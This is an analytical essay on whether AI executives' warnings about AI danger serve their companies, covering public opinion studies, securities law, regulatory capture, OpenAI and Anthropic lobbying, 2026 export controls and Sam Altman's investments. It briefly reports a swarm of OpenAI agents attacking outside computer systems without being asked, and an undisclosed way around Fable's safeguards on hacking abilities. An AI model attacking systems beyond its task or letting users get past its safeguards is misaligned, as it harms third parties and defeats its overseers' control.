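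Research on AI itself has mostly measured fear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a public talk at Harvard raised its median estimate of the risk AI poses to humanity's existence from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend, and people who come to fear AI more don't necessarily come to think it more useful.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing the inference that Serazio describes. They were mainly studying whether describing AI in human terms affects public perceptions, but they also asked 97 Americans for their opinions before and after reading a set of "Doomsday" articles, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

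Their views on whether AI would replace human work barely changed. Hou and colleagues asked six questions about this, including whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The combined answers were seven times more likely if the articles had made no difference than if they had made one. Taken separately, the results for doctors and teachers were inconclusive. The study had no comparison group for these readers, who were ordinary members of the public rather than investors or corporate buyers. Still, if people naturally reasoned from "could end civilization" to "can do office work", some sign of it should have appeared here.

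Direct evidence is missing, since none of these experiments gave people an AI executive's warning and then measured what they would pay for the product or the shares. The claim that such warnings sell AI rests on a plausible account of how people reason, and the closest test gives it little support.

### Public hostility

The drawbacks are easier to see. In an August 2026 interview with Time, quoted in Tangermann's *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said, "Clearly, people hate data centers — right now, at least," and added that people were "pretty negative on AI". Protesters were by then fighting data centre projects worth $130 billion. This opposition is a practical problem for OpenAI as well as an embarrassment, because the company has promised to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centres, and the data centres need sites.

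It is unclear how much of this hostility comes from executives' warnings. According to Tangermann, the protesters object to data centres because they threaten water supplies, raise the cost of living, pollute, and benefit only a few wealthy people. They would have those complaints even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. But the warnings probably add to the hostility. People who read the Doomsday articles thought worse of AI's effect on society after one sitting, and a resident with that view has less reason to accept a data centre nearby.

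Some of the hostility has been violent. Earlier in 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and days later someone fired a gun at it. Tangermann reports that the man accused of the firebombing had repeatedly warned that AI would exterminate humankind. Many people who don't run AI companies say the same, so his warnings don't show that executives' statements inspired the attack. Still, such attacks give executives a personal reason not to frighten people for publicity.

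### Warnings as evidence in court

People who sue an AI company can quote its executives' past warnings against it. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI on personal data without permission. Their complaint quoted Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They used it to argue that OpenAI knew about the dangers and went ahead anyway. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI quoted a different warning from 2015 to argue that Altman had won Musk's support by claiming to share Musk's fears.

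A quotation like this makes a company look reckless, but it may not help a plaintiff much in court. The 2023 plaintiffs dropped their suit within three months. A plaintiff suing over an injury usually has to show that the company could have foreseen that kind of harm. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, for example, a specific internal warning about medical advice would be much stronger evidence against OpenAI than a general fear that AI might destroy humanity.

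### Why vague claims are legally safer than specific ones

Securities law limits what a company can tell people who buy its shares, and the ban on fraud covers private companies as well as listed ones. In the US, a false statement generally counts as fraud only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The speaker must also have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true.

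Courts use the word "puffery" for praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, such as a company calling itself a world leader in innovation. Nobody can prove such a statement false, and courts assume that investors know how sellers talk. OpenAI's February funding announcement said that Codex, the company's coding tool, "brings the power of a top engineer to anyone who wants to build software". That is close to puffery, because no agreed test could show whether it is true. The announcement also said that more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work. An investor could check that number against the company's records, and OpenAI could be in trouble if it had made the number up.

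The law also gives some protection to predictions and opinions. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who says that AI may cause human extinction is giving an opinion about the future. To challenge it as fraud, an investor would need evidence such as private messages in which the executive called the idea nonsense. Warning of danger can also protect a company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to complain about a risk that the company disclosed.

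Specific falsehoods carry much more legal risk, as two cases of AI washing show. In the first, Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, said that it used its clients' data to help its AI "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it described. The company paid a $225,000 penalty in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could have done little about a boast that Delphia was good at spotting winners, but it could check whether the company fed its clients' data into an AI system.

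The second case concerns Nate, a private startup whose app was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. According to the prosecutors, Saniger told investors that the app could do this without human intervention, but it automated effectively none of the purchases, and contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

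The law therefore gives executives a reason to prefer grand statements to precise ones. An executive who says that AI will transform civilisation runs less legal risk than one who overstates how many purchases it completed last month. But the assumption that investors ignore grand statements fits poorly with Li's finding that listed companies' share prices rose for a while when the companies talked more about AI.

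OpenAI will face stricter rules when it goes public, which it now plans to do in 2027. A company selling shares in an IPO is liable for material false statements in its registration documents even if nobody meant to deceive. The extra protection that US law gives to listed companies' forecasts does not cover an IPO.

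## Whether calls for regulation protect the companies that make them

New rules can benefit a company that has to obey them if they hurt its rivals more. Many critics think this is why AI executives ask for regulation, and accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. In the critics' view, claims that AI is dangerous give lawmakers a reason to act, and the resulting rules cost every developer about the same amount, which only the biggest can easily pay.

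In this invented example, a law makes every AI developer spend $25 million a year on safety tests, auditors and secure computers. The last column shows what happens if lawmakers exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost with the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giant | $50 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mid-sized rival | $1 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% |
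| Startup | $50 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the startup would probably close. If the giant keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $62.5 million in new sales, only 0.125% of its revenue, to earn back its $25 million. It could therefore easily profit from the law by picking up a few customers from companies that closed. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing. The mid-sized rival still pays 50 times as much as the giant relative to its size, but it can probably survive.

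A rule that mainly causes delays, by contrast, gives the giant no advantage. If a new model adds 10% to each company's sales, a month's delay costs the giant about $417 million and the startup about $417,000, which is the same share of their revenue.

A law that required developers to be able to recall a model or watch how people use it would also in effect ban releasing models for free download, because developers can do neither once people have copied a model onto their own computers. Such a ban would help companies that sell access to their models.

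### Stigler's theory, and the bootleggers

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the general theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with millions of dollars at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't bother. One favour industries seek is control over who may enter the market. Stigler's example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

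Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why rules that protect companies often have sincere supporters. Baptists campaigned to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet. In the AI version, researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton are the Baptists and the companies are the bootleggers. An executive who sincerely fears AI and profits from the rules could be both.

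Rules can favour large companies even when nobody designed them to. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined how the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, affected more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. The study supports critics' claim that regulation can favour large companies, but it doesn't show that the advantage always lasts.

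### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and for audits by independent experts.

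This is the best single piece of evidence for the capture story, because the head of the leading company warned of disaster and then asked the government to control entry to the market, the favour Stigler described. But Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use). A week later, OpenAI wrote that models below a high threshold of capability should need no licences or audits. The companies most likely to cross such a threshold soon were Google, Anthropic and Meta, and all of them could have afforded to comply.

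Meta had a different reason to worry, because it was letting people download its models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research lab, made competition from such open models the centre of the accusation in an interview with the Australian Financial Review in October 2023. He said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it. Hinton replied that his own departure from Google did not fit Ng's theory.

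Ng could still be right about the companies, because some supporters of regulation can be sincere while others support it because they would profit from it. Ng also had an interest in the outcome, as the head of a fund that invests in AI startups.

### What OpenAI lobbied for

If OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out rivals, it should have supported strict rules when lawmakers wrote them. The EU's planned AI Act would impose heavy requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight on high-risk systems. In September 2022, eight months before Altman's testimony, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023 and reported that the European Parliament's version of the law had left out the wording OpenAI objected to. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for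 similar changes, so OpenAI may have had little influence on the result. Altman had also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

This could be consistent with Altman's testimony. He asked the Senate to license very powerful future models, whereas the European rules would have covered an existing model that OpenAI considered fairly harmless.

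California's Senate Bill 1047 is harder to explain this way. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and modifications of those models above a separate cost threshold. It would have required developers to test for catastrophic dangers and allowed the state to sue those who caused great harm by neglecting their duties. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

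SB 1047 resembled what Altman had asked for, with a high threshold that spared startups, but was milder in that it required no licence. OpenAI opposed it, as one would expect of an ordinary company facing rules that would bind it. Its preference for federal rules could also be sincere, since fifty sets of state rules would be a nuisance. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would have left them with few binding rules, state or federal.

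On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The kind of licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier would have had much the same power. Regulatory capture doesn't explain this change well, because OpenAI faced much stronger competition in 2025 than in 2023 and had more to gain from keeping rivals out. A critic could answer that licensing was no longer useful to OpenAI because the rivals that now mattered, such as Google, could all get licences. That is plausible, but it would mean OpenAI's leaders wanted a barrier only briefly.

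Political spending points the same way. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are better evidence of what people want than testimony is, because they cost something. On OpenAI's side, the large money went to fighting rules. (Brockman gave it personally, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI as a company wanted.)

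### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has supported binding rules more often, so the accusation fits it better. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

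Anthropic had just endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei replied to Sacks that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 crushes startups but, as in the example above, it doesn't protect a mid-sized rival. Sacks would have a stronger case if he could name a company that SB 53 had forced out of the market.

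### Danger talk as a distraction from binding rules

Kayser-Bril, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, accuses executives of talking about extinction so that lawmakers will pass fewer binding rules, which is almost the opposite of what Sacks alleges. In early 2023, European politicians were working on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

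The order of events fits the accusation, but von der Leyen had other reasons to want lighter rules, such as fear of falling behind American companies. Kayser-Bril also doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

The AI Act eventually passed, and it places extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models because of the "systemic risk" they may pose. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who share Kayser-Bril's worry that extinction scenarios distract lawmakers, point out that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047. Altman had signed the Center's extinction statement in 2023, and a year later OpenAI opposed the bill. Lawmakers may respond to talk of catastrophe with binding rules, even when an executive uses it to avoid them.

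### The government withdraws Anthropic's models

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens by comparing American politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The essay argues that governments are responding far too slowly to AI, but the American government acted very quickly days after it was published.

On June 12, Kahn reports, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said the order forced it to turn both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept users from Fable's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the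 method worked in only one narrow case and that other companies' models could do similar things.

Anthropic itself had emphasised those hacking abilities. In April it had limited the release of an earlier Mythos model because it considered the model too dangerous for general use. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote of the company, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

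The warnings may not have been the main cause of the export controls. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose and insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. But the controls would have been much harder to justify if Anthropic had described its product as a harmless office assistant.

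The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic had lost its best products for more than two weeks, just after filing confidentially for an IPO. Kahn thought the order might make investors warier, but any effect seems to have been small or brief. A funding round shortly before the order valued Anthropic at $965 billion. By late September its leaked IPO prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Seeking rules that shut down your own best product and leave your rivals' products on sale would be an odd strategy, even if, as a critic might say, the ban was good publicity.

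### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Anthropic's warnings affected other companies too. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's new approach to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The order says it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing", but the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models ten days later.

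OpenAI then agreed to a government request to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, the government approved a wider release on July 8, twelve days after the limited release. In practice, OpenAI had waited for the kind of permission Altman had recommended in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025.

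These restrictions applied to the leading companies and not to small developers, so they do not look like a barrier against startups. They caused delays, which in the example above cost the giant and the startup the same share of revenue, but here the startups faced no delay.

The framework could still lead to capture by another route. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order gives officials wide discretion and avoids the normal rulemaking process. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. When officials decide case by case under secret rules, a company may gain more from friends in the White House than from lawyers or safety tests. Conner warns in the Center for American Progress article that a president could hold back one company's model and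 approve one from a rival in which his family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that this has happened.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems without being asked. Amodei proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

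Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing for its IPO when it proposed a coordinated slowdown. The blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead for longer. Amodei wrote that a slowdown of this kind would not require companies to give up "commercial advantage".

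A slowdown could also save all of them money. Suppose four companies each spend $40 billion a year on better models, mainly to keep up with one another. If one cuts its spending by a quarter, it saves $10 billion but falls behind and loses customers. If all four make the same cut, each saves $10 billion and keeps its place. Companies that cared only about profit might therefore want such an agreement. But so would companies that cared only about safety, because a careful company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a careless one. A call for coordination is therefore very weak evidence of either motive.

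The replies from rivals are a little more informative. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. If the plan's main effect were to keep Anthropic in the lead, its rivals should have been the first to object. But agreeing in public required nothing of them, and they may have hoped for time to catch up.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs cite the executives' public replies to Amodei and a July statement by senior employees of several companies, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

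The plaintiffs do not object to a company that slows down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. They have a good legal reason not to challenge lobbying. In *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that had run a publicity campaign to win laws against their competitors in trucking, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid companies to seek such laws, even when they want to destroy the competition. A company that wants protection from its rivals therefore takes much less legal risk by asking Congress for it than by arranging it with the rivals directly.

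Amodei had anticipated the legal problem; he wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

The plaintiffs have identified a real danger, because an exemption for safety talks could also cover talks about prices or release dates unless it is carefully drafted. But public statements in favour of an idea are weak evidence of a secret deal. If the companies did agree to slow down, the agreement did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Cyber in November. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements, so claims of danger evidently also serve people suing the industry.

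### Anthropic's leaked bill

On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement on AI safety at the White House. According to Basu, it made self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming AI failures. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but Trump called it only "morally binding". The agreement supports Kayser-Bril's accusation better than Sacks's, because months of alarm had produced a promise that no court can enforce. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was just "a start".

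In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

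In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns.

The draft does look useful to Anthropic. By the company's account of the June incident, a narrow trick for getting around Fable's safeguards would probably not have met the new standard, so the government could not have used this law to withdraw the models. Letting companies pay their evaluators is also risky. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments while being paid by the banks that sold them. The agencies had a reason to be lenient even without being paid for a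 particular rating, because an agency that was too strict could lose the next job.

But these provisions protect Anthropic from the government rather than from its competitors. A startup would benefit just as much from the high standard for blocking a model. The bill is evidence of capture in the broad sense of rules that serve the companies they govern, but it does little to support the claim that regulation shuts out rivals.

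Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft turned proposals the company had made for months into legal language, and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted. He explained that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that a bill a company shows to Congress becomes the starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

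In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a much broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included embedded evaluators and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is riskier for the company than signing a statement, because it lets outsiders see its secrets and mistakes. When Anthropic circulates a new draft, it should become clear whether the company will lobby for the speed limits as hard as it lobbied for its first draft.

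### How much of the capture story holds up

The record supports the claim that warnings about AI's dangers can lead to rules, and that AI companies then try to shape those rules in their favour. OpenAI did this in Brussels, and Anthropic did it with its leaked bill. There is also decent evidence that the companies like voluntary commitments, which let them look responsible without giving regulators much power.

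The evidence that AI companies use danger claims to shut out smaller rivals is much weaker. Altman's licensing proposal is the strongest support for the claim, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Altman later turned against requiring government approval. SB 1047 and SB 53 both had thresholds that spared startups. Regulation could most plausibly hurt downloadable models, because a threshold based on training cost does not spare a large developer like Meta that gives its models away.

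The companies also have less control over the results than the story implies. To get friendly rules through fear, a company would have to predict how a hostile or impulsive government would react. In June 2026, after months of telling officials that its models were dangerous, Anthropic learned of their response in a letter that did not specify the danger.

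## What Sam Altman owns and could gain

At the May 2023 Senate hearing where he proposed a licensing agency, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and that it paid him enough for health insurance. That makes it harder to accuse him of talking up OpenAI's products to get rich. But he has large investments in other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI.

### Salary and shares

OpenAI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, list no pay for Altman in 2018 and modest sums since. In 2023 he received $64,957 plus $11,044 in other compensation, which matches the total reported in *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024). In 2024 he received $65,638 plus $48,036 in other compensation, or $113,674. By Fore's figures, the average OpenAI employee received about 13 times that amount in stock alone in 2025.

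Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He told Vanity Fair, in an interview published on October 5, that he had only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He does not appear to have been granted shares since.

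Altman came closer to owning shares in September 2024, when OpenAI was raising money at a $150 billion valuation and news reports said he might receive 7% of the company. That stake would have been worth $10.5 billion then and, before dilution, $87.5 billion at the November 2026 valuation. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman equity but said it had not discussed a specific figure or made a decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*.

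Some of the pressure to grant Altman shares came from investors. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, both said investors were concerned that he had no stake. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told Fortune that people would typically worry about a chief executive who "didn't have aligned interest". Investors fear that an executive without shares won't try hard enough to raise the price, while critics of AI hype think that one with shares will try too hard.

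Altman might still receive shares one day, but that doesn't give him a clear reason to exaggerate now. If the board promised him a fixed percentage of OpenAI, he would want the highest possible valuation. If it gave him options to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant, he would do better if that price was low, as in the studies of option grants at listed companies.

### The list shown in court

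The best account of Altman's other investments comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These five came up most in the dispute or made up most of the value:

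| Company | What it does | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million | Payments for ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Joint work on AI for designing proteins |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
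| Reddit | Online discussion boards | None (sold by then) | $200 million data deal in 2024 |

Forbes put Altman's fortune at about $4 billion in May 2026, so Helion, Stripe and Retro account for nearly two-thirds of it. The rest is harder to trace. Fortune (2024) reported Bloomberg's estimate that he had $1.2 billion in the Hydrazine Capital venture funds and $434 million in another group of funds, Apollo Projects. He has also invested in private companies that don't disclose the size of his stake.

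Most of these shares would be hard to sell quickly, but Altman can benefit from a higher valuation without selling. He has pledged startup shares to JPMorgan as security for a line of credit, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. A lender will usually let him borrow more when the shares are worth more.

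### Which claims would make his investments more valuable

Helion matters most among Altman's holdings, and it benefits from claims that AI is all-powerful. The company had no revenue when Altman testified, so its price depends on how much electricity investors think it will sell and to whom. If they expect AI to take over much of the world's work, they will also expect enormous data centres that need a lot of electricity. A 10% rise in Helion's value would add $170 million to Altman's stake.

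Claims that AI is dangerous are more likely to hurt Helion. A government that took them seriously might limit the training of new models, and data centres would then need less electricity. The claims could still help Helion if they convinced investors that AI will be powerful but didn't lead to such limits. Talk about AI probably matters less to Helion's price than whether its machines work. GeekWire noted in its report on Altman's testimony that no company had yet shown that fusion could produce commercially viable power.

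The other large holdings also benefit more from optimism about AI than from fear of it. Stripe earns money when people buy things online, so it gains if investors expect AI to create many new businesses or to do people's shopping for them. A warning that AI agents can't be trusted would make customers less willing to let agents spend their money. Retro gains from the belief that AI will speed up drug discovery, but a warning that AI could help someone design a virus might lead to restrictions on the kind of biological model it uses.

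Of Altman's holdings, Cerebras is the most directly connected to AI, but it matters the least to him financially. Even if its shares rose tenfold, he would gain less than $29 million.

Altman also co-founded World, an identity project originally called Worldcoin, and fear of AI can help sell its product. World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them a digital credential that proves they are human. The credential becomes more useful as AI gets better at impersonating people. In July 2025, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had already defeated most of the ways people prove who they are, and that he was very nervous about a coming fraud crisis. A bank that believed him would have good reason to consider products like World's.

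World may also benefit from displays of AI's power. In February 2024, OpenAI unveiled Sora, a model that made realistic videos, and the price of World's cryptocurrency more than doubled in about a week. Cryptocurrencies were generally rising at the time, so Sora may not explain the whole increase. The list shown in court does not include World's developer, so it gives no value for Altman's interest in the project.

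World therefore gives Altman a financial reason to warn about bots and fraud, but little reason to warn about human extinction, which iris scans would not prevent.

### Deals between OpenAI and his own companies

Much of the criticism of Altman's investments concerns self-dealing, which means using a position of trust in one organisation to arrange deals that benefit yourself. If OpenAI overpaid for Helion shares, for example, Altman would gain even if he had never talked about AI in public. Hype could benefit him separately, by raising the price of Helion shares without any deal with OpenAI.

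Altman's largest proposed deal was for OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to a May 8 letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Investors had previously valued Helion at $5.4 billion. Altman owns about a third of the company, so at the new price his stake would have risen on paper from about $1.65 billion to about $10.7 billion before dilution, a gain of about $18 for every dollar OpenAI invested.

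OpenAI turned down the investment. But it made a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026). Helion then used the deal to attract other investors. So Altman could benefit from the deal even though OpenAI hadn't bought any Helion shares or, as he pointed out in court, received any power.

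Altman answered the charge by testifying that he had stepped back from decisions about the first Helion agreement, in 2024. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and had not signed it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies explored a larger deal.

When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That definition leaves out other ways he could influence a deal. He had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, which he did for years while chairing Helion's board. Employees assessing Helion for OpenAI may find it hard to forget that their boss owns a third of it. The House letter quotes a report that some employees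 avoided an online channel about the $500 million proposal for fear that their messages might end up in court. But OpenAI rejected the investment, which suggests that its safeguards had some effect.

Altman was more closely involved in the Reddit deal. His Reddit holdings were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in March 2024, and two months later OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's data. Reddit's shares rose about 10% after the announcement, which would have added about $60 million to a stake of that size. Altman testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said other people were in the room and the board had to approve the final terms. He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", although he had helped negotiate the deal.

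The Cerebras deal is far bigger, at $10 billion, but Altman's stake in the company is so small that it gives him little reason to favour it. Cerebras is therefore probably the mildest of these conflicts of interest, although ranking them by deal size alone would make it look like the worst.

Claims about AI's power could also benefit Altman by helping OpenAI raise money, which would let it spend more on companies he partly owns. Nobody has shown that he made a public claim for this purpose, and a strict recusal policy would make it harder for him to steer OpenAI's money to those companies.

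### What the investigators asked, and what the jury decided

The House committee said it was investigating whether companies use money from nonprofits to "artificially inflate valuations" of startups in which their executives hold shares. It asked OpenAI for a briefing and for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. OpenAI had said in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed, that it had a written policy, required annual disclosure of conflicts and enforced the rules, but it had not made the details public.

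On May 12, the Republican attorneys general of ten states asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its IPO, writing that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". The SEC declined to comment. In June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI, but ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) describes that investigation as one into customer safety.

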